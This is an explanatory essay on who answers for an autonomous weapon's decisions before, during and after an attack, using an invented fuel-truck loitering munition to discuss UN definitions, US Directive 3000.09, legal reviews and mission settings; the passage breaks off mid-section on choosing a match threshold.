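# Who answers for an autonomous weapon's decisions before, during and after an attack

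## What are the three phases, and what does it mean to answer for a decision?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without a human operator carrying out those steps. The United States Navy has used one such weapon, the Phalanx, since 1980, and more than twenty other states have adopted it. The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects ships. It searches for incoming missiles, tracks them, fires and checks the result with no input from its crew during the engagement. Guns of this kind have mostly fired at missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) expects machine learning to extend autonomous targeting to more kinds of targets and places.

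When a soldier fires a rifle, one person chooses the target and shoots within seconds, and investigators know where to begin. With an autonomous weapon, that choice is spread over months or years. The design-time phase, which engineers also call "offline", covers everything before launch, including engineers' decisions about what the sensor can recognise and a commander's decisions about where the weapon will search and for how long. During the runtime phase, the weapon is active, and operators may or may not be able to stop it in flight. The post-engagement phase covers assessment, review and correction after an attack, when other people try to work out what happened.

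### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States have argued for more than a decade over how to define autonomous weapons. They do so in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. On 4 September 2026 the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) adopted a characterisation by consensus. It covers weapons and other technology "operating together" if the combined system is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

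The word "capable" means that a system counts because of what it can do, regardless of its designers' purpose or its primary function. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained this shortly before the text was adopted without a vote, in a session that the United Nations transcribed. The group had considered and left out proposals based on purpose or primary function. A weapon built to destroy vehicles therefore counts if it can kill the driver.

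A weapon stays in the category even if a human sets its target parameters. The group's draft of the previous December, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), said this explicitly. The final wording is more complicated, and the chair put on record how to understand it. If people name a category of targets and the system determines which objects within that category to engage, the system is still autonomous. This does not apply if the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined a specific group, such as a particular formation they have identified. Similarly, the US Department of Defense's directive classifies a weapon as "semi-autonomous" if it is meant to engage only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. The American definition of a fully autonomous weapon includes weapons that an operator can override.

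The phrase "selecting a target" is therefore odd, because people and the machine each do part of the selecting. Sari describes selection in military doctrine as the gradual narrowing of a pool of candidates. The operator picks the category and the system finds an instance of it. Selection can be called fully automated only if the definition leaves out the operator's part.

Two objections to the UN wording bear on accountability. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, find it far too broad because it could cover even a weapon that attacks only equipment, since its debris can fall on an inhabited area and kill someone. That is a serious problem for anyone drafting a ban but a smaller one for accountability, because the question of who answers arises for a broad class of weapons as much as for a narrow one. The other objection concerns the words "operating together".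 EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post also by Sari, considers networks in which one sensor spots a possible target, another node validates it and a third fires, with the roles changing as circumstances do. Nobody can then fix in advance which components make up the weapon, so nobody can fully list in advance the engineers whose work contributed to a given strike.

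### An invented example: the fuel trucks

Consider an invented case. An army launches a loitering munition, a drone that carries explosives and circles over an area until it finds something to strike. It is to look for military fuel trucks. Its mission settings, the limits that people give a weapon for one mission, confine it to an area of 10 by 10 km, to 40 minutes and to two engagements at most. (Many loitering munitions destroy themselves in their only strike. This one carries two charges and can release them separately.)

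The commander chose "military fuel trucks" as the target, but nobody chose the particular truck that the munition finds at a crossroads in minute 31. That truck may have been outside the area at launch. The munition therefore falls within the UN characterisation. A munition that could attack only five trucks its crew had already picked out would fall outside it. It is less clear whether this munition falls outside the characterisation when its crew uses it only against trucks they have already picked out, because the characterisation depends on what a weapon can do.

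### Where each phase begins and ends

The design-time phase ends at launch. It involves two groups of people who may never meet, and the word "offline" doesn't distinguish between them.

The engineering group builds, tests and approves the munition, and includes the officials who buy weapons. Its members work for years, for missions they cannot foresee, and their decisions apply to every munition of the type. A briefing note by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, listed on the UN disarmament office's page for the 2026 talks, places several of the decisive steps in procurement, when officials specify how people and machine will interact and lawyers carry out the legal review. In that review, a state checks whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances.

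The people who prepare a mission have hours, sometimes minutes, to do it. They know the roads, the weather and the latest reports of trucks, but they can't change the sensor or the software. If the weapon hits a civilian tanker, the cause may be an engineer's poor choice of training images or a planner's decision to include a busy road, and an outside observer can't tell which by looking at the result.

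The engineering phase can also resume between missions. A software update may change what the munition recognises as a fuel truck, and the people who wrote the update are then engineering the weapon again, even if they work close to the front. The GGE on LAWS draft called for a new review of changes that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets.

Runtime lasts from activation until the weapon strikes, returns after a recall or shuts down. In the example, the crew activates the munition at launch, so there is no gap between the phases. Its runtime ends when it has used both charges, an operator recalls it or the 40 minutes are up.

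The post-engagement phase begins after each strike, so it can overlap with runtime. Suppose the munition hits its first truck in minute 12. Damage assessment of that strike can start at once, while the munition searches for another 28 minutes with one charge left. If the assessment shows that the truck was carrying milk, someone may still be able to prevent a second mistake. Later, the findings of an investigation can be a reason to change the settings for the next mission or send the munition back to its engineers.

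### Where the division comes from

The division into three phases is older than autonomous weapons. Scholars of public administration have long distinguished the limits a principal sets for an agent in advance, the informal steering while the agent works, and the account the agent gives afterwards. Writers on human control of weapons adopted a similar scheme, but at first they applied it to a whole war, with phases before, during and after hostilities.

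The Comprehensive Human Oversight framework draws it around the deployment of a weapon, and adds a second dimension. It crosses the three periods with three layers. The technical layer is the machine with its inputs, feedback and outputs. The socio-technical layer consists of the people who operate it, and the governance layer of the institutions that supervise those people. Each of the nine resulting cells should hold some means of control. Here is how the framework's developers filled them with the instruments that the Dutch armed forces use for existing weapons:

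| Layer | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Mission mandate from the UN or NATO | Targeting process | Evaluation for parliament |
| Socio-technical | Rules of engagement, area of responsibility | Forward air controller, who can apply different levels of control | After-action report, which goes through the military police to the public prosecutor |
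| Technical | Weapon control status | Feedback loop, in some guided missiles | Battle damage assessment |

The cells depend on one another. Damage assessment informs the after-action report, and these reports should inform the evaluation of the mission. That evaluation should shape the next mandate but often does not, perhaps because the UN or NATO writes the mandate while a national government evaluates the mission.

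Autonomous weapons create problems in two cells of the middle column. The operators have set the goal, but they have no means of controlling the particular actions a fully autonomous weapon takes to pursue it. No independent institution monitors the weapon while it is active. For existing weapons, the targeting process fills that cell, but the military runs it without outside monitoring, and a military court hears about violations only later.

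This conceptual framework is fitted to the instruments of one country, the Netherlands. It identifies missing controls but doesn't measure how often their absence leads to harm. The instruments in its "before" column are mandates, rules of engagement and weapon settings, which all concern a mission. The column leaves out testing, purchasing and legal review, so the framework includes mission planners but largely omits engineers.

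Engineers return to the discussion when it covers a weapon's whole life cycle. The GGE on LAWS draft of 2025 called for human judgement and control throughout that cycle, and for considering responsibility and accountability throughout it too. Kuwali's *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality* sets out a "chain of responsibility" that scholars have recommended. Designers and manufacturers answer for defects and inadequate safeguards, programmers for algorithms that they intentionally design and that foreseeably violate the law, commanders and operators for deploying the weapon without proper human control, and the state for failures of regulation and review. This is a proposal, and existing law does not fully match it. States are also wary of it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) records that the final UN text no longer refers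 to design and development.

### Four ways of being answerable

People use "responsible" for several relations that can come apart, and much of the confusion about autonomous weapons starts there.

Authority is the recognised power to make a given decision. In the example, the commander has the authority to order the launch, but the technician who readies the munition does not, even if the technician could reach the switch.

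The kind of responsibility that matters most before an attack is the job of making sure something gets done. For example, a test engineer is responsible for checking that the sensor can distinguish a fuel truck from a milk tanker, but has no authority to launch anything. Responsibility can also mean blame for something that has already happened. Blame requires that a person had the capacity to act responsibly, was causally linked to the harm and did something wrong, so holding the job is not enough.

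Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. After the strike, the commander has to tell an investigator why the search area included a road that civilians use. The duty exists even if the commander did nothing wrong, and the explanation may show that.

Liability is exposure to a legal sanction or a duty to compensate. If the burned truck belonged to a dairy, the state may have to compensate the dairy.

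An officer can therefore be accountable for a decision without being liable for anything, and a state may be liable even if no individual deserves blame. None of the four relations applies to the munition itself. The GGE on LAWS draft stated that the law of armed conflict binds states, parties to a conflict and individuals, and that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

Accountability can fail at several points. The munition may burn up with the only record of what its sensor detected. If the record survives, the operators may lack the skill to interpret it. Even if they can explain everything, there may be no institution that requires them to do so.

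That last failure is about forums, the bodies before which someone has to answer. The nearest forum is military discipline, under which a superior can reprimand an officer or remove them from command. It applies to members of the armed forces but usually not to a private company's engineers, who answer mainly to their employer and its customer. Professional codes also bind engineers, but few strong institutions enforce them. Criminal courts, whether military, civilian or international, try individuals and must normally find a guilty state of mind as well as a harmful act. In civil courts, the injured can seek compensation from a state or a manufacturer where the law lets them sue.

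The remaining forum is between states, where one state can hold another responsible for the wrongful acts of its armed forces through diplomacy, arbitration or an international court that has jurisdiction. Kuwali argues that this holds even when a machine carried out the act. State responsibility is separate from individual criminal responsibility, and pursuing one does not rule out the other.

### Who decides what in the fuel-truck mission

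| Phase | Who | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Design-time: engineering | Procurement officials | What the munition must be able to do, and how operators can intervene |
| | Company engineers | Sensors, training images, and how close a match must be before the software treats an object as a military fuel truck |
| | Test staff | Which conditions to test, and whether the results are good enough |
| | Legal reviewers | Whether the munition's use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances |
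| | Senior defence officials | Whether to put it into service |
| Design-time: mission settings | Intelligence staff | What to report about trucks and civilians in the area |
| | Commander, with a legal adviser | Target type, area, 40 minutes, two engagements, conditions for aborting, and whether to launch |
| Runtime | Operator, if the radio link holds | Whether to recall the munition |
| | No person | Which truck to strike, and when |
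| Post-engagement | Damage assessors | What the munition probably hit |
| | Commander | Whether to report an incident and suspend further missions |
| | Investigators and prosecutors | Whether to open an inquiry or bring charges |
| | Engineers and commanders | What to change before the next launch |

The worry about a "responsibility gap" comes from the row without a person. A responsibility gap is a harm that seems to call for blame when nobody meets the conditions for bearing it. Every other row has someone in it, and the commander appears in several, since the commander both draws the search area and decides whether to report what happened inside it.

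## Who answers for how the weapon is built, tested and approved?

Before a commander sees the fuel-truck munition, engineers and officials have determined most of what it can mistake for a fuel truck. They work roughly from requirements to controls, though they often go back a step after bad test results.

### From requirements to controls

A procurement office usually writes the requirements, with advice from the armed service that wants the weapon. "Find military fuel trucks" is a poor requirement because no test can show whether the contractor has met it. "Detect nine in ten fuel trucks of these four models, by day, on paved roads" is better because it can be tested, and a later commander can see from it that the weapon wasn't required to work at night. In the United States, the rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09.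 The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the writing of testable requirements for everything except the AI, and the chief digital and AI officer issues guidance for the AI. Procurement officials can know which war the army is preparing for, but not who will be using the weapon in ten years, or where.

The contractor's engineers normally choose the training data, the labelled images from which the software learns what a fuel truck looks like. They know what is in the collection, but they may not notice a pattern in it. If every fuel truck in the images is dusty and every milk tanker is clean, the software may learn to look for dust. The engineers also cannot know whether the enemy will later paint its fuel trucks white. The directive calls for data sources that the relevant personnel can audit. A purchaser has to secure access to those sources in the contract, often before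 the contractor has collected any images.

Target classes are the categories of object that the software may treat as targets. Choosing them is formally a military decision, but engineers influence it because they know which categories the sensor can distinguish. A sensor registers shape, size and heat, but an object is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it brings a definite military advantage. A dairy tanker that carries diesel to a tank unit can therefore be a lawful target, while an army fuel truck that aid workers have taken over may not be. Engineers can measure how well the software distinguishes two shapes, but they cannot know in advance what a truck will be carrying on the day of an attack.

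The software gives each object a score, and engineers choose the score above which it counts as a match. With a lower threshold, the software correctly identifies more fuel trucks but also mistakes more milk tankers for them. Test staff measure how often each happens, and the approving officials decide whether both rates are acceptable.

Those rates can mislead, because the share of matches that are wrong also depends on the mix of traffic. In an invented example, the software recognises 95% of military fuel trucks and wrongly matches 1% of civilian trucks. On a test range with 500 of each, it would produce 475 correct matches and 5 wrong ones, so about 1% of its matches would be wrong. On a road with 20 military fuel trucks and 980 civilian trucks, the same software would match 19 of the military trucks and about 10 of the civilian ones, so about a third of its matches would be wrong. Test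 staff know the two rates, but only the people planning a mission can estimate how much of the traffic is civilian.

Rare errors are also hard to measure. Software that wrongly matches 1% of civilian trucks would still pass a test on 300 of them without a mistake about one time in twenty. So 300 trials without a mistake are fair evidence that the error rate is below 1%, but they can't show that it is as low as one in a thousand.

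The American directive does not set an acceptable number of unintended engagements. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never engaging a target. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Someone still has to choose a figure for each weapon and should be able to explain it later.

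Engineers also build in limits that a commander cannot loosen. The munition's software might reject any search area larger than 20 by 20 km, or end the mission if satellite navigation fails. The directive requires weapons to complete engagements within the time and area that commanders and operators intend. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get an operator's input before continuing. If the enemy is jamming the radio link, it must end the engagement. Engineers can test how the munition behaves when navigation fails, but they can't predict how often that will happen. In a war with constant jamming, a munition that always aborts is useless, and the army may press the engineers to remove the limit.

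Finally, the directive requires the operator interface to show trained operators which actions are theirs and which the system will perform, give feedback on the system's status, and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Designers can watch crews use the interface in trials, but they know much less about how a tired crew with four munitions in the air will read the same screen.

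The official who approves the munition takes responsibility for all of these choices, usually based on a summary. That does not settle whether a court could still convict a programmer or make the company pay.

### What the legal reviewer asks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of victims of war, requires the treaty's parties to check whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The duty applies while a state is studying, developing, buying or adopting a weapon. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its directive also requires legal reviews.

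A reviewer, typically a military or ministry lawyer with technical advisers, first establishes what the weapon does and how the armed forces expect to use it. The reviewer then checks whether a treaty bans it outright, as one bans blinding lasers. No treaty bans autonomous weapons as such. Next, the reviewer asks whether the weapon by its nature causes unnecessary suffering, or is indiscriminate because nobody can direct it at a specific military target or limit its effects. The munition carries an ordinary explosive charge and can distinguish some trucks from others, so it would probably pass.

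The review then becomes harder, because the munition's software helps tell a combatant from a farmer. Lawyers reviewing a rifle can leave that judgement to the soldier. Here the reviewer has to ask whether a commander could use the munition lawfully, given the error rates from testing and the places where the army expects to fight. Commanders must also weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage and take precautions to reduce that harm. If the software can't make these judgements, the reviewer has to be satisfied that people can make them before launch, for every strike the munition might carry out in its 40 minutes.

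The reviewer can approve the weapon, approve it with conditions, or refuse. Conditions are appropriate when a weapon is lawful in some places but not in others. The reviewer might approve the munition only for use in daylight, outside towns, and with software no later than the version the test staff examined. These conditions have no effect unless the people who plan missions know about them. A refusal does not have to end the project, since engineers can change the design and submit it again.

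The review covers how a state expects to use the weapon, and the reviewer does not have to consider every possible misuse. No international body checks the result, and the protocol does not require states to publish it, so the reviewer answers mainly to the ministry that wants the weapon.

### When a software change needs a new review

A legal review covers only the version of a weapon that the reviewer saw. Most weapons change too slowly for this to matter, but software that keeps learning during missions can change without anyone deciding that it should. Two munitions from the same factory may come to treat the same tanker differently, and the original review would then cover neither. The simplest remedy is to freeze the software before launch and let it learn only between missions, when engineers can test the result.

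If a weapon's learning is frozen between updates, someone has to decide which updates matter. The UN draft's test is whether a change significantly affects targeting. Directive 3000.09 is more specific. It requires new senior approval for an approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures differ so substantially that the weapon falls outside what the officials approved. Only a change to the algorithms is necessarily a software change, so an army that moves the munition from desert to suburb may need new approval even if the code stays the same.

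The directive also requires tests for smaller changes. After a weapon's first operational tests, staff must check that further changes have not degraded critical safety features, using automated tools and simulation where feasible. They also look for new "operating states", which in the munition might include searching, tracking and waiting for an operator. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation can order extra tests for a new or revised state. If engineers change how the weapon moves between states, for example by letting it go straight from tracking to attack, staff may have to test the whole system again.

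Critics usually object that this is impractical when updates come weekly. If a full review takes three months, engineers will have released about a dozen newer versions by the time the lawyers finish. Meanwhile, the enemy has changed its decoys, and crews are flying software that its engineers consider out of date. The delay can also be worse for civilians if the waiting update corrects a tendency to attack milk tankers. The directive itself requires tests to show, before fielding, that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

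The objection is a good reason not to review every update in full, but it doesn't justify skipping reviews. Lawyers and testers can approve a range of changes in advance and specify the tests that each update within the range must pass. A correction to the battery display needs only a routine check. New winter images of the same four truck models require repeating the recognition tests, and a named engineer could sign off the result. A new review should follow if engineers add a target class, lower the match threshold below the approved value, remove a condition for aborting, or extend the weapon to a new kind of terrain.

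Two weaknesses remain. The people who want an update often decide whether it counts as minor, and they have a reason to say it does. Small changes also add up, so after twenty minor updates the software may be very different from the version the lawyer reviewed. Each update should therefore be compared with the last reviewed version. The directive's test for senior approvals does this by comparing a modified weapon with the previously approved one.

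Nobody can fly 300 trials every week, so most automated testing takes place in simulation. The simulation includes only the decoys and disguises that engineers have thought of.

### Who approves a weapon in the United States

Under the 2023 directive, an autonomous weapon that is not exempt needs approval from three senior officials before formal development begins and again before fielding, when the armed forces make it available for operations. Breaking Defense reported at the time that science and technology work can go ahead before the first review. The directive does not ban any particular kind of autonomous weapon.

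| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that the interface, training and doctrine allow for it |
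| Testing | Plans for realistic tests exist | Testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions |
| Failures | The design reduces their likelihood and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and staff monitor changes in environment, data and use |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

Both approvals apply the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026), citing an American government paper of 2018, explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and can vary even between functions of one weapon. The standard does not require manual control. Flexibility makes sense for rules that cover both ship defences and loitering munitions, but it makes it hard for an outsider to show that an official applied the standard wrongly.

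Some weapons are exempt from the senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if none of their modes is intended for autonomous operation. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attack are also exempt, as long as their targets are objects. The Phalanx would normally qualify for this exemption. There are similar exemptions for the defence of uncrewed vehicles and for autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Acquisition rules must require staff to document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding.

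The fuel-truck munition attacks instead of defending, so it would need both approvals. Adding a second mode in which the crew picks every truck would not exempt it, because it would still have the autonomous mode. American commanders also need the senior officials' approval before they modify an exempt weapon, or use it in a way that takes it outside its exemption.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress now requires the Pentagon to notify lawmakers of any waiver and to report every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

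It is unclear whether the 2023 text is still in force in December 2026. On 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the department to issue an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) argued for a limited revision of the definitions in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update*. The department has to notify Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, so Congress should at least have a record of any new version.

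The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI, which worries some in Congress. A week after it appeared, Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid rewrite. He asked how the department would protect troops and allies if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced the scope for human judgement. The memorandum also requires the government to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system the armed forces depend on without federal knowledge and approval. Some official would then have to answer for approving a contractor's major update.

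A directive is also easier to change than a statute. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the existing review process into law and add criteria for testing. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would also require weapons to keep records of target selection data and logic. Under the draft, the operational test office would have to ensure that weapons work against enemies who adapt. The Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two thirds. If the cut goes through, the approving officials may have to carry out the same duties with much weaker evidence.

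### Named officers in Britain, layers of control in Australia

The British Ministry of Defence relies more on named people. Its Joint Service Publication 936 covers military AI in general, including AI in weapons. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website, version 1.1 dates from 13 November 2024 and its standard is "appropriate human oversight". Under the publication, the main defence organisations appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers, who answer for how their organisations apply the rules. Britain must also carry out legal reviews because it is a party to Additional Protocol I.

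The American chain of responsibility centers on two approvals. In Britain, a senior officer stays responsible between approvals, which suits software that changes every few weeks because there is always someone to ask about the latest version. But officers change posts, and one person may oversee dozens of systems. If an investigator asks why someone accepted a certain error rate four years ago, the current officer can explain only what a predecessor wrote down.

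Australia presented its "system of control" to the UN talks in 2019. It described control of a weapon as building up in layers, from design, testing and the Article 36 review through training and rules of engagement to evaluation after use, rather than depending on one person at one moment. This is a realistic picture of how armed forces work, and it gives engineers a recognised place in the chain. The risk is that each office treats another layer as the real safeguard. If testers assume that the rules of engagement will keep the munition away from civilian roads, while planners assume that testers have shown it can handle those roads, the munition could still hit the tanker with every layer in place.

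### What Dutch officers expect of advance reviews

These systems all rest on the assumption that people can learn enough in advance to approve or refuse a weapon. *Ethical Oversight Under Fire* (Schipper, 2025), a master's thesis at Radboud University, examined that assumption in the Dutch army. It drew on three policy documents and eleven interviews with people in operational, legal and technical roles. It looked for gaps using the Comprehensive Human Oversight framework, which divides oversight into three periods and three layers.

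Schipper found that the law of armed conflict and clear lines of responsibility are deeply embedded in the army's culture, but that three weaknesses persist: the limited feasibility of robust Article 36 reviews before use, the handing of targeting decisions to machines that cannot reliably meet legal requirements, and weak accountability in reviews after use. The framework helped to locate these gaps but offered no way to close them.

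In the thesis, Schipper also considered judging a weapon by its observable behaviour instead of its internal workings. Under this approach, called the Glassbox framework, people translate a norm into behaviour they can check. That works for a rule such as "stay inside the search area", because anyone with position data can see whether the munition complied. Schipper found it much less useful for distinction, proportionality and necessity, which depend on understanding the situation. For example, a tester cannot confirm that the munition would recognise a truck whose destruction would be disproportionate.

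Eleven interviews in one army cannot show how often advance reviews fail, and the study covers what people expect of such weapons more than how they have been used. The finding is still plausible, because engineers, testers and lawyers can know only so much before anyone has chosen the place and day of an attack. Schipper recommends continuous testing, better control of data and lasting cooperation with industry. A review before fielding can still rule out a bad weapon and attach conditions to a useful one, but only the people planning the mission can judge whether a particular place and time meet those conditions.

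## Who answers for the settings of a particular mission?

As delivered to an army unit, the fuel-truck munition can search for four models of truck on any paved road in daylight. A commander then sets the limits for a particular attack, including where the munition will search and for how long. The legal reviewer may have ruled out towns, but did not know which road the commander would choose or who else would be driving on it. The commander and her staff have to find out who else will be on that road.

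### What the commander can set

The commander chooses target types from a library that engineers have loaded into the weapon. Work (2021) explains in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* that American autonomous weapons compare what they sense with such a library and attack only objects that match an entry in it. The armed forces also restrict the area and duration of the search.

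Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, gives the example of LOCAAS, a small loitering weapon that engineers developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles (about 160 square km) and destroy anything that matched its target library. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because Pentagon leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially if commanders enlarged the search area or lengthened the mission. A data link to an operator could have solved the problem, but it would have cost more and created new vulnerabilities.

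Whether a limit is tight depends on where the weapon is used. In 1979 the US Navy fielded CAPTOR, a mine anchored in deep water that released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. It could wait far longer than 40 minutes, yet Work considers the risk of an unintended engagement to have been extremely low. There were no civilian objects at that depth, the mine did not respond to surface ships, and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were. Unintended engagements are much harder to avoid on a road, because the people the munition must not hit are using it at the same time as the trucks.

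The commander's other settings are the number of engagements, the match threshold and the conditions for aborting. The cap of two engagements limits the damage if everything else is wrong. Engineers may let her raise the match threshold above the lowest value that the officials approved. One condition for aborting might be finding a truck within 200 metres of a building. (States at the UN talks have drawn up a similar list of limits.)

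Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* argues that a commander who sets such limits can exercise more control than an operator who intervenes at the last minute. It concedes that commanders rarely know fully how a system will perform or how the surroundings may change. Commanders don't need to write code, just as they don't need to know the physics of a bullet, but they need someone to explain the risks of using the weapon in the conditions of that mission.

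### How Aegis captains write their rules in advance

The US Navy has decades of experience with settings of this kind. Its Aegis combat system connects a warship's radar to its weapons, and the radar can track more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). A watch of ten or twelve people has to deal with those targets, so a captain can decide in advance how the ship's computer should respond to particular threats by approving rules the Navy calls doctrine statements.

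Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes the four levels of automation available. In manual mode, sailors carry out each engagement themselves. "Semi-Auto" automates part of the preparation for a shot, and "Auto SM" automates more of it, but both still require a person to act before the ship fires. Under "Auto-Special", the computer fires at anything that meets the parameters unless someone stops it. The captain can combine these, for instance by using Auto SM against aircraft and Auto-Special against cruise missiles, which give less warning.

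Starting months before the ship sails, a board of officers and senior enlisted sailors drafts the statements, using intelligence about the region and expected missions, and the captain approves them. When the ship arrives, the crew first switches the weapons off with a hardware key and runs the statements against the real surroundings to see whether anything there would make the ship fire in peacetime. An army could test the fuel-truck munition the same way, by flying the sensor over the road without explosives for a few days and counting how many milk tankers the software would have attacked.

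Only the captain may activate the statements, unless she delegates this in writing to the tactical action officer, who runs the watch. *Battle Orders*, an undated Navy training presentation, tells captains to state in their orders how much latitude that officer has to release weapons. Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the Navy's Aegis training centre, told Scharre that he was comfortable sailing for months without any statements active, provided he had tested them and could switch them on in seconds.

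The procedure makes it fairly clear who answers for a setting. Scharre contrasts Aegis with the Army's Patriot air-defence system in 2003, when crews chose among a handful of modes and designers had written the rules for those modes years earlier. If a Patriot fired at the wrong aircraft, its crew could explain why they had chosen a mode, but they might not know why it worked as it did. An Aegis captain can be asked about the rule because she approved it for that deployment.

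Rules written with time to think can also be better than decisions made in a hurry. In 1988, during a gun battle with Iranian boats, the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an airliner for a fighter. The captain ordered it shot down, killing all 290 people on board. Scharre argues that an Aegis system running well-written doctrine should not have fired, since the aircraft was following a commercial route and transmitting an identification signal.

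Aegis is nevertheless a favourable case. The crew stays with the weapon and can disable it, and few civilian objects behave like a cruise missile heading for a warship. The software is also easier to understand. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the American advocacy group ARI, notes that Aegis and Patriot use deterministic if-then rules, whose results engineers can in principle specify completely. A captain can read a rule about speed and heading and work out what it will do, but she depends more on test results with image-recognition software because she can't read it that way.

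### What Article 57 requires of the planner

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I lists the precautions that armed forces must take to protect civilians when they attack. Several bind "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which in the example means the commander and the staff who prepare the mission. They must do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it, and must not launch an attack if they expect civilian harm to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Most of these duties also bind states that are not party to the protocol, such as the United States, as customary law.

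Before launch, the commander can largely meet the duty to choose suitable means by comparing the munition with alternatives, such as a drone whose crew would confirm each truck, and by choosing the time of day when the road is emptiest. If a crewed drone is available and would do the job just as well with less risk to civilians, she needs a good reason not to use it.

Verification is harder, because she can't check the particular truck that the munition will find in minute 31. Before launch, she can verify that the enemy army uses these four models, that it moves fuel on this road, and that the software can recognise the models in this weather. Supporters of autonomous weapons would say that a well-tested sensor completes the verification. That is plausible where almost everything that looks like the target is the target, as with CAPTOR, but much less plausible on a road that the army shares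 with dairies.

To weigh civilian harm in advance, the commander has to imagine the strikes her settings would allow. Suppose she would accept a fuel truck burning on an empty road, but not beside a bus. If the munition can't detect buses, she can exclude the stretch of road with bus stops, or launch after the last bus has gone. If she can't rule out the strikes she considers unacceptable, she hasn't finished weighing the harm.

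Lawyers can disagree about what counts as "the attack". If it is the whole 40-minute mission, the commander may weigh the total expected harm against the value of destroying two fuel trucks, and the mission can be acceptable even if it includes a strike that would be unacceptable on its own. If each strike is an attack, the settings must be tight enough that every foreseeable strike they permit is acceptable on its own. The second reading protects civilians better and fits how commanders think about strikes with ordinary weapons, but it also rules out many missions.

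The article also requires cancelling or suspending an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This duty extends beyond planners. Before launch, the commander can only prepare for it, by writing abort conditions and keeping a link that may let an operator recall the munition. Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) doubts that a fully autonomous weapon will ever respond as well as a person to new information, such as civilians appearing unexpectedly.

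Article 57 also requires constant care to spare civilians throughout military operations. A commander who could easily have kept a video link to the munition, and chose not to look, would struggle to show that she took such care, even though she might seem safer without the link because nothing "becomes apparent" if nobody is watching.

### How quickly the judgement goes stale

A judgement about a radar station on a hill may hold for months. The Tomahawk anti-ship missile of the 1980s had harder targets, because ships move. According to Work, if the missile found no ship at the expected position, it searched an area large enough to cover how far the ship could have sailed since launch. On open water, the radius of that area grows in proportion to the time since launch, so doubling the time quadruples the area and is likely to bring more other ships into it.

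A truck travelling along a road at 60 km/h crosses the munition's 10 km search area in ten minutes, so the through traffic could change completely several times during the mission. If a drone photographed the road 20 minutes before launch and the munition finds its truck 31 minutes after launch, the picture is by then 51 minutes old and nearly useless for knowing which vehicles are there.

A week of such pictures may still be a good guide to the usual traffic, and that is mostly what a commander can rely on. But traffic can change without warning. An evacuation order would fill the road with families, and a fuel shortage might bring civilian tankers never seen there before. It would be sensible for an approval to expire, say after 30 minutes without a launch, unless the intelligence staff confirm that nothing like this has happened. During the mission, only someone still receiving information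 can notice such a change.

### Choosing a threshold for this road

The commander also needs an estimate of how many vehicles on the road are military, because it affects what a test result means for the mission. Suppose 200 vehicles pass through the area during the mission and 10 of them are military fuel trucks. Engineers have tested a looser threshold, which detects 90% of military fuel trucks and wrongly accepts 2% of civilian vehicles, and a stricter one, which detects 70% and wrongly accepts 0.2%.

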